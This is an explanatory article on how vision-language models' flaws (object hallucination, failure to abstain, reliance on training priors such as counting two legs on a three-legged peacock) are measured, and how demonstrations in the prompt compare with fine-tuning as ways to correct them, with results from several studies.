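# Correcting vision-language models with demonstrations in the prompt or by fine-tuning

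## The flaws, how they are measured, and two places to correct them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures, but the models make some characteristic mistakes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of a peacock with three legs as its running example. When asked how many legs are visible, a VLM will often answer "2". That is wrong for this picture, but it is true of real peacocks and of practically every peacock in the model's training data.

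Someone who wants to correct the mistake can change the prompt or the model. To change the prompt, the user puts a few solved cases before the real question, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5" and a picture of an ordinary parrot with the answer "2". Each solved case is a demonstration, or "shot". Researchers call the resulting change in the model's answers in-context learning, although the model itself stays the same. To change the model, a developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on many leg-counting pictures with correct answers.

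### From picture to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of open models, describes a typical connector, a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual vectors into one "visual token". The language model then processes both the visual tokens and the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors sit in the input like those of any other token.

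Several early experiments with demonstrations used an older design that keeps the image out of the text sequence. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, and its open imitations work this way. Their connector, a "perceiver resampler", condenses each image into a small fixed number of vectors. Extra attention layers between the language model's own layers then read from these vectors. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that a resampler can reduce an image to 64 tokens with little loss in performance on most tasks other than reading text.

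Other models use more tokens per image. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, starts with 4,096 patches for an 896×896-pixel image and averages them down to 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The newer Gemma 4 lets the developer choose among budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens, according to Google's documentation page *Vision understanding*. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. A Qwen3-VL prompt with 32 demonstrations at that size, plus the image in question, therefore holds 33 × 784 = 25,872 image tokens, about a tenth of the longest input the model accepts.

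All of those tokens belong to the context, which is everything the model takes as input while producing an answer: instructions, demonstrations, images, the question and the part of the answer already written. The context lasts for one request or conversation. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model turns any input into an output. They stay the same between requests.

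The peacock error could start in any of the three parts, so *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines each part separately. The encoder may fail to register the third leg, the connector may lose that information, or the language model may receive it and still produce the usual number. Demonstrations can help only in the last case, or something close to it, because the encoder in these designs processes each image by itself, so the peacock's vectors are the same whether or not an image of a five-legged dog precedes it. Fine-tuning can change whichever parts the developer chooses to train. The first stage of Qwen3-VL's own training updated only the connector, and later stages updated all three parts.

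### The flaws

In *Beyond Task Performance*, Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) examine five flaws besides leg-counting and tie them to the common demand that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless.

Object hallucination is the mention of an object that is not in the image, such as a bench in the caption of a photograph without one. Jing and colleagues use the term more widely to include wrong attributes and wrong relations, such as saying a dog is on a table when it is lying under it. A failure to abstain occurs when the model answers a question the image cannot settle, such as naming a colour for the bus in a picture that has no bus. Weak compositionality means that the model handles the words of a sentence but not their arrangement, so it may accept "a cat chasing a dog" as a caption for a dog chasing a cat. Poor explanations are reasons that do not fit the image or do not support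 the answer, even when the answer is right. Weak instruction following includes writing a one-line caption instead of the detailed description requested.

The peacock example falls under reliance on training priors. A training prior is a regularity learned in training, such as "birds have two legs", that can override what the image shows. Wang and colleagues distinguish the prior answer, which fits the regularity, from the grounded answer, which fits the image. For an ordinary peacock, both answers are "2", so a correct reply is no evidence that the model counted anything. Counterfactual images separate the two answers because they are edited to make the prior answer wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a set with 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They kept the main question neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?") because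 many earlier tests had put the false suggestion in the question, which makes it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording caused the error.

The last flaw is unsafe answers, which a model should have withheld, such as directions for misusing a chemical whose label appears in the photograph. The categories overlap a good deal. For example, a model that invents a bench may be relying on a training prior, since many photographs show people sitting on one.

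### The measures, and what each one misses

For object hallucination the standard measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It relies on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human captions and with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program picks out the objects that a model's caption names, maps synonyms to the 80 categories ("player" becomes "person"), and checks them against the labels and the human captions. There is a per-caption version and a per-object version:

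$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues give captions from two models for one photograph. The first caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the photograph. One of the three objects it names is absent, so its CHAIR score, where lower is better, is 1/1 per caption and 1/3 per object. The second caption mentions only the woman and the phone, and scores zero on both measures. Together, the two captions score 1/2 per caption and 1/5 per object.

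CHAIR does not penalize omissions, so a model can score well by writing very little. The wording of the instruction also affects the score, partly because it changes the caption's length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the same models two instructions with nearly the same meaning, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". For one model, mPLUG-Owl, the second instruction increased the average caption from 36 words to 99 and the share of captions with an invented object from 25.4% to 76.8%. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but the captions in their study averaged about nine words.

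One remedy is to report recall next to CHAIR, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does. Recall is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Another is to request long captions from every model, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does with detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. CHAIR scores for captions this long are not comparable with scores for one-sentence captions. Neither remedy extends the measure beyond its 80 categories of object, so a caption that gave the three-legged peacock two legs would not worsen a model's score.

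Li and colleagues' alternative, POPE, replaces the caption with yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions name objects that are present, and half name objects that are absent. POPE picks the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The test does not depend on caption length, but it does not show what the model would have mentioned unprompted.

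With yes/no questions balanced like this, guessing gets 50% right, and so does answering "yes" every time. Accuracy should therefore be compared with chance, which is also 50% for compositionality tests that ask whether a caption fits an image, if fitting and unfitting captions are equally common. For a question with six equally likely options, chance is 16.7%. A score above chance can still mislead. In CREPE, one of the compositionality benchmarks that Shukor and colleagues use, the false captions tend to be longer than the true ones and do not always make sense, so a model could reject them without using the image.

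A model that always gives the prior answer scores close to 100% on ordinary images and zero, well below chance, on counterfactual ones, so an average over both kinds depends mostly on the proportion of each. Vo and colleagues also measure a bias rate, the share of answers that match common knowledge instead of the image. Answering "2" for the peacock raises the bias rate, while answering "4" is equally wrong but doesn't raise it, and suggests trouble with counting.

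For abstention, Shukor and colleagues use a question set called TDIUC, in which about 22% of the sampled questions are absurd for the image they come with. The model should reply to those with a fixed keyword. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fell on absurd questions, recall is the share of absurd questions on which it abstained, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

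Suppose that 22 of 100 questions are absurd and the model abstains on 20, of which 11 are absurd. Precision is 0.55, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.52. A model that never abstains scores zero and one that always abstains scores 0.36, so a small improvement on a low score may only mean that the model abstains more often. F1 also doesn't measure whether the answers to the sensible questions are right, so accuracy has to be reported with it. The absurd questions are also an easy case because they have nothing to do with the image, whereas users will more often ask about something relevant that the image doesn't show.

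CIDEr measures how closely a text resembles what people wrote for the same image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, reduce words to their stems and break each text into sequences of one to four words. A sequence counts for more if it is frequent in the text and for less if it turns up in the descriptions of many images, so "cell phone" outweighs "on a". With $g^n(c)$ for the weighted counts of $n$-word sequences in the model's text $c$, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ for the human texts,

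$$\text{CIDEr}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of counts have the same proportions and 0 when they share nothing. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes CIDEr-D, a now widely used version that adds safeguards against padding and repetition. Papers usually rescale the result, so reported values can exceed 100 and are not percentages.

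This calculation doesn't use the image. In Rohrbach and colleagues' example, the caption with the invented bench gets a CIDEr score of 0.87 and the correct one gets 0.54. Shukor and colleagues also use CIDEr to grade explanations against human ones. The problem is arguably worse there, because a sound reason in unusual words scores low, and a model can raise its score by picking up the annotators' phrasing, which demonstrations and training examples from the same dataset both supply. Instruction following has no comparable formula. Instead, GPT-4 grades each reply against a reference answer that GPT-4 also wrote, from text alone, so the score partly reflects how much a reply resembles GPT-4's own writing.

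### Changing the context or changing the weights

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $I$ for an image, $Q$ for a question and $A$ for an answer. With $k$ demonstrations in the prompt, the model draws its answer to a new question $(I_q,Q_q)$ from

$$p_{\theta}\big(A \mid D,\,I_q,\,Q_q\big),\qquad D=(I_1,Q_1,A_1),\dots,(I_k,Q_k,A_k)$$

Only $D$ is new, and $\theta$ is the same as before. With $k=0$ the prompt is zero-shot. (Shukor and colleagues follow Flamingo's practice and call a prompt zero-shot when it has two examples with the images removed, which makes their baseline slightly different from others.) Fine-tuning leaves the prompt alone and changes the subscript:

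$$p_{\theta'}\big(A \mid I_q,\,Q_q\big),\qquad \theta'=\theta+\Delta\theta$$

Training finds a $\Delta\theta$ that improves the model's performance on a set of examples, as measured by the developer's chosen objective. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps $\theta$ fixed and stores the change in small added matrices.

The same solved leg-counting pictures could serve as $D$ or as training data. As $D$, they affect only the requests that include them. Training on them changes $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and that change applies to every later request, including those that have nothing to do with legs.

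The two corrections can be compared on reliability, generalisation, side effects and resource use. Reliability is how often the correction removes the flaw, and how much this varies with the choice of demonstrations or between training runs. Generalisation is whether the correction also works on animals, objects and kinds of question that were not in the examples. Side effects are problems the correction causes elsewhere, such as new hallucinations, or forgetting, where the model loses earlier abilities after fine-tuning on something new. Resource use includes the labelled examples, the computation for training, and the extra tokens in every prompt. Few studies try both corrections on the same model and flaw with the same examples, so a difference between two published scores may be due as much to the model or the test as to the method.

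## How demonstrations in the prompt affect an answer

Demonstrations usually come from a pool of solved examples, such as the training split of the dataset that supplies the test questions. The choice of a few examples, their order and their layout with the images can change a model's score by many points, partly because a model can benefit from a solved example without learning what it was meant to teach.

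### Choosing the examples

Many experiments pick demonstrations at random. The main alternative is to retrieve, for each new question, the solved examples that most resemble it. Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, tested a standard retrieval method called RICES (retrieval-based in-context example selection). It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and texts into comparable vectors, to score each candidate $i$ against the new question $q$:

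$$S_{iq}=s(I_i,I_q)+s(Q_i,Q_q)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two vectors, and the $k$ candidates with the highest totals go into the prompt. If the candidates were ordinary photographs, the demonstrations chosen for the three-legged peacock would mostly show ordinary peacocks with the answer "2".

Baldassini and colleagues mainly tested IDEFICS, a 9-billion-parameter open imitation of Flamingo. Compared with random selection, RICES raised its scores by 2 to 5 points on most question-answering datasets and by 10 to 50 points in classification. However, the classification gains hardly depended on the language model, since a vote among the labels of the 16 retrieved examples, each weighted by $e^{S_{iq}}$, was about as accurate as IDEFICS with the same 16 examples in its prompt.

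Balancing the labels of retrieved examples, so that each possible answer appears equally often in the prompt, made both IDEFICS and the vote less accurate. Balancing is a natural precaution against a model that favours the most common label, but here the imbalance was presumably informative. If twelve of the sixteen nearest pictures show terriers, the new one probably does too.

Retrieval also depends on having a pool that matches the questions. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval with random selection on OK-VQA, a set of commonsense questions about photographs. Retrieval did better when the demonstrations came from OK-VQA itself, but worse when they came from TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in the picture. A user who wants to correct a flaw on new material will often have only a pool that doesn't match.

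Retrieval can also choose examples that are too similar to one another. Five photographs of thirty-year-olds, for instance, do little to help a model estimate a child's age. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) trained a separate selector, LSD, to build the set one example at a time. LSD starts from the nearest neighbour and is rewarded for each addition according to how much it reduces the VLM's average error. On five datasets with numerical answers, this more diverse selection did better for factual quantities such as age, while nearest neighbours remained best for subjective ratings.

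How much demonstrations matter depends on whether the task needs them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ActICL*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B with and without four demonstrations per question. On TextVQA, it scored 73.5% with none, 72.8% with random ones and 74.3% with similar ones. On VL-ICL Bench, a collection of tasks that mostly make no sense without examples, it scored 29.3%, 56.2% and 69.5% under the same three conditions.

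### Order and layout

RICES puts the most similar example last because models tend to give the latest examples the most weight. This order encourages models to copy the last answer. With retrieved examples, 12% of IDEFICS's answers to visual questions, excluding yes/no answers, matched the last demonstration's answer word for word, regardless of the number of shots. For captions, the share was 24% with four shots and 4% with 32. With random examples, exact copies were extremely rare. When Baldassini and colleagues reversed the order, IDEFICS copied the last answer less often, but it still copied recent examples more than similar ones. Copying is often harmless because the most similar example tends to have the right answer. But if the example most similar to the three-legged peacock is an ordinary peacock, the model that copies it gives the prior answer.

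Inside each demonstration, the image normally comes first, then the question and the answer. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Qin and colleagues in which this internal order mattered more than the order of the demonstrations. The text around the demonstrations also matters. In *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.8% on a set of rule-learning tasks when given demonstrations in a single message. Adding one general sentence telling the model to look at the demonstrations raised the score to 60.5%.

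A model also needs some training on interleaved images and text to benefit from demonstrations. Dos Santos and colleagues compared seven models on captioning. Those trained on documents that interleave images and text mostly improved with more demonstrations, while those trained only on single image–text pairs got worse. One of the latter, LLaVA v1.5, had a CIDEr-D score of zero with eight demonstrations. Instruction tuning improved the captions that Idefics2, a successor of IDEFICS, wrote without demonstrations, but with many demonstrations the tuned version scored about 20 points below the untuned one.

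### What a model can take from a demonstration

Suppose the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" and the prompt shows, in order, a five-legged dog ("5"), an ordinary cat ("4"), an ordinary parrot ("2") and a three-legged duck ("3"). The three-legged peacock comes last. Its grounded answer is "3" and its prior answer is "2".

A model could learn the answer format from these demonstrations, a bare numeral instead of a sentence. That alone can raise a score, because many benchmarks accept only an exact match. Huang and colleagues show a case in which OpenFlamingo, another imitation of Flamingo, got no credit for a correct two-word answer because the reference answer was one word. A model could also learn the set of possible labels, here the numbers from 2 to 5, which would narrow the choice but not determine the answer. It could copy an answer, most likely the one for the duck.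 Or it could learn the rule, which is to report the number of legs in the picture even when the animal normally has a different number. Only learning the rule would correct the flaw on new animals.

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related distinction from research on text models, between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the demonstrations show the model which of its existing abilities to use, while in task learning the model picks up a new relation between inputs and answers from them. Leg-counting is closer to task recognition, since a VLM already has some ability to count and the demonstrations would mainly get it to use that ability instead of relying on what it knows about birds.

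### One prompt under three controls

If the model answers "3" for the peacock, it may have copied the duck's answer, applied the rule, or counted the legs only because the question asked for a number. Experimenters tell these possibilities apart by changing the demonstrations and comparing the answers. Shuffling the labels pairs the same four pictures and answers wrongly, for example dog "3", cat "2", parrot "4", duck "5". Removing the images leaves only the questions and answers. The arbitrary-label test changes the question to "Which class is this?" and the answers to made-up words, such as "dax" for animals with an unusual number of legs (the dog and the duck) and "wug" for the others.

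The table shows what an idealised model would say about the peacock in each case.

| Demonstrations | Takes only the format | Copies the last answer | Counts, ignoring the demonstrations | Learns from the image–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Labels shuffled | 2 | 5 | 3 | misled, perhaps 5 |
| Images removed | 2 | 3 | 3 | nothing to learn from |
| Arbitrary labels | a guess | dax | a guess | dax |

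Shuffling detects the model that copies the last demonstration's answer, because its output changes from "3" to "5". It does not detect the model that counts without using the demonstrations. That model is right in the first three rows, so it might seem to have learned from the demonstrations. The arbitrary-label test does detect it, because nothing in the peacock's picture shows that it belongs to the class "dax". The copying model happens to be right in this test because the duck comes last, so the experimenter has to ask many questions and vary the last label until copying does no better than chance. If a model still scores well above chance, shuffling the made-up labels should bring its score back down.

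A drop in accuracy after removing the demonstration images can also be misleading, because the prompt no longer alternates between images and text. Dos Santos and colleagues therefore tried replacing the images with black ones. Before instruction tuning, Idefics2 lost a lot of accuracy without images, especially with few demonstrations. It did about as well with black images as with real ones, so the loss seems to have come from the unfamiliar layout.

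### Whether models use the demonstration images

An early study by Baldassini and colleagues in 2024 suggested that the images in demonstrations have "little to no influence", but its results support this much better for visual question answering than for classification or captioning. They gave IDEFICS 16 random demonstrations, then removed the images or replaced them with random ones. Scores on visual questions fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, compared with 9.5 points when the demonstrations' questions were replaced with random ones. Classification accuracy dropped almost to the zero-shot level without the right images, as expected if the labels mean little alone. In captioning, captions without images added 31 points to the zero-shot score, and the images added another 20.

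Dos Santos and colleagues found that most of their seven models wrote about equally good captions when the demonstration images were replaced with black ones. This is weaker evidence that models ignore demonstration images than it seems, because the researchers chose each demonstration for its resemblance to the new picture. Its caption therefore roughly described the new picture, even when the demonstration's image was black. The result also covers only models with at most 9 billion parameters.

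Huang and colleagues tested whether demonstrations help on tasks that a model can attempt without them. They compared each model's zero-shot accuracy with its best result at one, two, four or eight shots, which favours the demonstrations because the best of four results tends to be partly luck. Even so, zero-shot accuracy was often higher. With demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 89.0% to 87.7% on science questions and from 63.0% to 60.5% on M³CoT, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, though it gained about four points on OK-VQA. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations did not change the overall pattern, nor did correcting that reasoning. The largest gains seem to come from learning the answer format. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA, where scoring depends on matching the reference answer, but stayed at 84.0% on a commonsense dataset where another language model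 judged the answers.

These results leave open whether the models cannot use demonstration images or did not need them. To test this, Chen and colleagues built TrueMICL, a set of 867 examples in seven tasks whose rule appears only in the demonstrations. In the clock task, for example, the answer is the product of the two numbers that the hands point to, but the text never mentions multiplication. Qwen2-VL averaged 36.4% with no demonstrations, 41.0% with four that lacked images, and 77.7% with four complete ones. On VQAv2, an ordinary question-answering dataset, it scored 78.6%, 78.7% and 79.1% under the same conditions, so the images made almost no difference there. The Sudoku task in TrueMICL depends less on demonstrations than intended, since Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the puzzles without any. Weaker models also gained less from the images. Idefics3, for example, went from 29.1% without them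 to 42.0% with them.

Models learn less from demonstrations with images than from demonstrations in text. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two using the same problems. Each problem contains one object of an odd colour and one of an odd shape, and only the demonstrations show which of the two is the right answer, so a model without demonstrations should get about half right at best. Four text demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 38.8% to 88.4%, while four with images raised it from 45.2% to 63.6%. Gemma-3-12B gained 42 points from text demonstrations and 28 from image demonstrations. The gap was smaller in the larger version of each model.

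Wang and Li also looked at attention, which determines how much each token draws on other tokens. In the middle layers, the answer in each demonstration drew mainly on the correct object in its image, even in prompts where the model's final answer was wrong. The position that produces the final answer drew on the demonstrations only in later layers, where attention was less focused on the correct object. This suggests that the model identifies the rule but does not apply it to the new question. To test whether the focus matters, Wang and Li forced the model to spread its attention evenly over all image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about what it scored without demonstrations. But the intervention may disrupt more than this focus, since it reduced Gemma-3-27B's score to 0%, compared with 48.0% without demonstrations.

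The proposed fix, Mapping-Guided Inference, needs no training. It copies the attention pattern from the layer with the sharpest focus into the later layers. Gains on four tasks ranged from 0 to 1.1 points, so the diagnosis may be incomplete, or copying attention may be too weak a fix.

Shabtay and colleagues ran the most informative controls, using the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Earlier tests had kept TrueMICL's own questions in the prompt, which partly reveal the task, for example by asking for "the mathematical result" of two numbers. The first control replaced these questions with a general instruction, and accuracy on the clock task fell from 70.4% to 12.8%. The model could read the images well enough, because it scored close to 100% when it first transcribed them into text and then answered from the transcription.

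Under the general instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 66.6% on five TrueMICL tasks with four demonstrations. Shuffling the answers reduced this to 35.7%, shuffling the images to 36.1%, and removing the demonstrations to 32.4%. Mispaired demonstrations barely helped, so the model had been learning from the pairing of image and answer. It does use demonstration images when nothing else in the prompt reveals the answer, although it uses them poorly on some tasks. Demonstrations of a different rule reduced accuracy to 16.4%, well below the accuracy with no demonstrations.

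### Training a model to use demonstrations

Several groups have tried to improve this ability by training, which gives up one of the main attractions of demonstrations. The lightest method is DARA (Dynamic Attention Reallocation), which Chen and colleagues introduced together with TrueMICL. The model computes a score $S_{ij}$ for how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, and DARA multiplies it by a learned factor wherever $j$ belongs to an image:

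$$S'_{ij}=f_j\,S_{ij}$$

Each image has one trained factor for each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) in the first layer of the language model. With four demonstration images, the new image and 32 heads, there are 5 × 32 = 160 factors. All other weights stay fixed. Training used the 30 solved examples that come with each task, and in Qwen2-VL it increased the share of attention on images from 28% to 46.7%.

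With four demonstrations still in the prompt, DARA raised Qwen2-VL's TrueMICL average from 77.7% to 83.0%, while a small LoRA trained on the same examples reached 80.2%. Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision gained seven to eight points. Newer models have benefited less. Shabtay and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 62.3% on 11 tasks both with and without DARA, and Li, Tang and colleagues measured a gain of 2.8 points on one reasoning benchmark and a loss of 1.4 on another. Someone with 30 labelled examples of the task and access to the weights could also fine-tune the model on the task directly.

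*Watch and Learn* changes the training data instead. Shabtay and colleagues built MIME, a set of 23,578 synthetic puzzles in which one to five solved pictures precede an unsolved one. The puzzles involve polygons, abstract shapes, coloured grids, arithmetic on triangles and counting objects. Every puzzle comes with the same general instruction, which never states the rule, so the model has to work it out from the solved pictures. They trained three models on MIME with LoRA and tested them on 11 other tasks, again with the general instruction. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 62.3% to 77.4%, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 57.2% to 65.3%, and Granite-Vision-4.1-4B from 37.7% to 55.7%. On five TrueMICL tasks, the trained Qwen model scored 76.2%, about the same as the much larger Claude Opus 5 at 76.1%.

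Much of the gain comes from hiding the rule. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the same puzzles with the rule written in the prompt improved its TrueMICL score at four shots by only 12.3 points, compared with 22.0 when the rule was hidden. The researchers also tested a variant called Demonstration Text Attention Dropout (DTAD), which deletes each demonstration's answer with probability one half during training so that the model has to draw information from the picture alone. DTAD left average scores about the same but made the model less sensitive to the layout of the prompt.

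After training to follow demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 12.8% to 62.8% on clocks and from 72.1% to 98.2% on Open MI, a test in which ordinary objects have invented names, but it did not improve at reading text in images. Without demonstrations in the prompt, it was about as prone to object hallucination as before, scoring 88.8% on POPE before training and 88.9% after.

Training also made the model more dependent on its demonstrations. With four demonstrations, the MIME-trained Qwen model scored 88.6% on the TrueMICL tasks, but its score fell to 10.0% when the demonstrations showed a wrong rule, lower than the untrained model's 16.4%. This drop is expected in a model that follows examples closely, and it matters to anyone whose demonstrations might contain mistakes.

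MIME needs only one round of training, after which a user can put any demonstrations in the prompt. That training requires access to the model's weights, which users of closed models lack. ActICL avoids this requirement by training a separate agent to choose the demonstrations. The agent, itself a VLM, writes queries to search a bank of solved examples, reads the promising ones in full, adds them to the prompt or drops them, and stops when it judges the set sufficient. It first learns to imitate its own successful searches, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward that rises with the accuracy of the resulting answers and falls with the number of tokens used.

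Over seven benchmarks and three models, ActICL beat similarity-based retrieval by an average of 11.6 points. Only part of that gain came from better selection, because the agent also answered the questions and had been trained to do so. Li, Tang and colleagues separated the two effects. Given the same four retrieved demonstrations, the trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% on a mathematics benchmark and the untrained version scored 54.3%. The gain over retrieval was smaller when the agent only chose four demonstrations for a model it had not been trained with. For GPT-5.6-Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, this gain averaged 3.5 points on three benchmarks. Ordinary retrieval had improved on using no demonstrations by only about one point.

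## Five flaws tested with demonstrations

Developers usually correct a VLM's flaws with more training. One method is instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Shukor and colleagues instead put demonstrations in the prompt, which requires no further training. They tested this approach on object hallucination, abstention, compositionality, explanations and instruction following.

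The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 80 billion parameters, all of which copy the Flamingo design. Six are versions of OpenFlamingo and four of IDEFICS. The researchers drew demonstrations at random, gave no written instruction with them, and ran each experiment three times with different demonstrations. The two text-only examples in their "zero-shot" prompts matter a lot for one of the results.

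The table shows average scores for two models without instruction tuning. The standard deviation over the three runs was about one point or less, except for explanations, where it reached three points.

| Measure | Model | Zero-shot | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (CHAIR), % | OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
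| | IDEFICS-9B | 31.4, or 5.0 with no examples at all | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Caption CIDEr | OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 78.1 | 87.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| | IDEFICS-9B | 63.2, or 40.2 with no examples at all | 100.5 | 102.2 | 102.2 | 103.2 |
| Abstention F1 | OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 29.0 | 28.3 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| | IDEFICS-9B | 26.9 | 32.0 | 47.5 | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| Single-word caption changes, % correct | OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 53.9 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
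| | IDEFICS-9B | 58.1 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Explanation CIDEr | OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 56.2 | 61.4 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| | IDEFICS-9B | 67.4 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 90.2 |

### Object hallucination

Four demonstrations reduced the share of OpenFlamingo's captions with an invented object from 7.2% to 5.0%, but 32 demonstrations raised it to 9.0%. CIDEr rose throughout, so choosing the number of demonstrations by CIDEr would have meant picking the setting with the most hallucination.

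Part of the increase probably comes from captions that name more objects. The per-object score, which is the share of objects named by OpenFlamingo that were invented, was about the same with 32 demonstrations (6.7%) as zero-shot (6.6%), though it was lower with four (4.2%). If a faulty caption usually contains just one invented object, dividing the per-caption score by the per-object score gives the average number of objects in a caption, which rises from about 1.1 zero-shot to 1.3 with 32 demonstrations.

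Whether demonstrations reduce hallucination in IDEFICS-9B depends on the baseline. Four demonstrations nearly doubled the share of captions with invented objects compared with no examples (from 5.0% to 9.4%), but cut it by more than two thirds compared with two text-only examples (from 31.4%). The 31.4% may be an artefact, since two captions without pictures show the model how to write a caption but give it no reason to look at the image. Going from 4 to 32 demonstrations made almost no difference (9.4% to 9.6%). Shukor and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations amplify hallucination, especially in small models, but the evidence for a steady increase comes mostly from OpenFlamingo v2. In the first version of OpenFlamingo 9B, the share hardly changed, from 13.5% with 4 demonstrations to 14.1% with 32.

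A written instruction in the prompt to leave out any object not present in the image did not help OpenFlamingo v1 9B. At four shots, 15.3% of its captions were faulty with the instruction and 13.5% without it.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, repeated the captioning test on IDEFICS-9B and also measured recall.

| Condition | Captions with an invented object, % | Named objects that are invented, % | Recall of real objects, % |
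|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.9 | 5.6 | 30.7 |
| 4 shots | 7.2 | 5.6 | 39.7 |
| 8 shots | 7.0 | 5.4 | 41.0 |
| 16 shots | 7.7 | 5.6 | 42.1 |
| 32 shots | 16.8 | 9.8 | 42.6 |
| LoRA trained on 1,000 captions | 17.4 | 11.6 | 42.9 |

Up to 16 shots, this looks like a reasonable trade-off, because the captions mention many more of the objects in the picture and each mention is no less reliable than before. The 32-shot result is worse, because hallucination doubles and recall barely changes. Shukor and colleagues saw no such jump in hallucination at 32 shots in the same model, and nothing in the two set-ups clearly explains the difference.

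Fine-tuning with LoRA on ordinary captions produced about as much hallucination as 32 demonstrations did, with about the same recall, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to demonstrations. But better recall doesn't seem to require that much hallucination. Jiang and colleagues' method, which trains small added vectors to imitate the effect of demonstrations, reached 43.3% recall with invented objects in only 8.5% of captions.

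A second group has confirmed that more of IDEFICS-9B's captions include objects that aren't in the image when the prompt has demonstrations than when it has none. But the model dates from 2023 and uses the older Flamingo design to process images, so the result may not carry over to current VLMs.

### Abstention

Demonstrations helped most with abstention. On the TDIUC questions, where the keyword for abstaining is "doesnotapply", IDEFICS-9B's F1 score rose from 26.9 to 67.5 with 32 demonstrations, and OpenFlamingo v2's rose from 29.0 to 56.4.

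Scores start low partly because a model can hardly produce the keyword before it has seen it. If 22% of the demonstrations are absurd questions, as in the test set, a four-shot prompt has a 37% chance (0.78⁴) of containing none of them, and a 32-shot prompt has about a 0.04% chance. Shukor and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction that told the model the keyword and when to use it. In OpenFlamingo v1 9B, the instruction raised F1 from 31.0 to 38.3 at four shots but made no difference at 16 or 32. F1 without the instruction climbed to 63.9 at 32 shots, so the demonstrations evidently conveyed more than the keyword.

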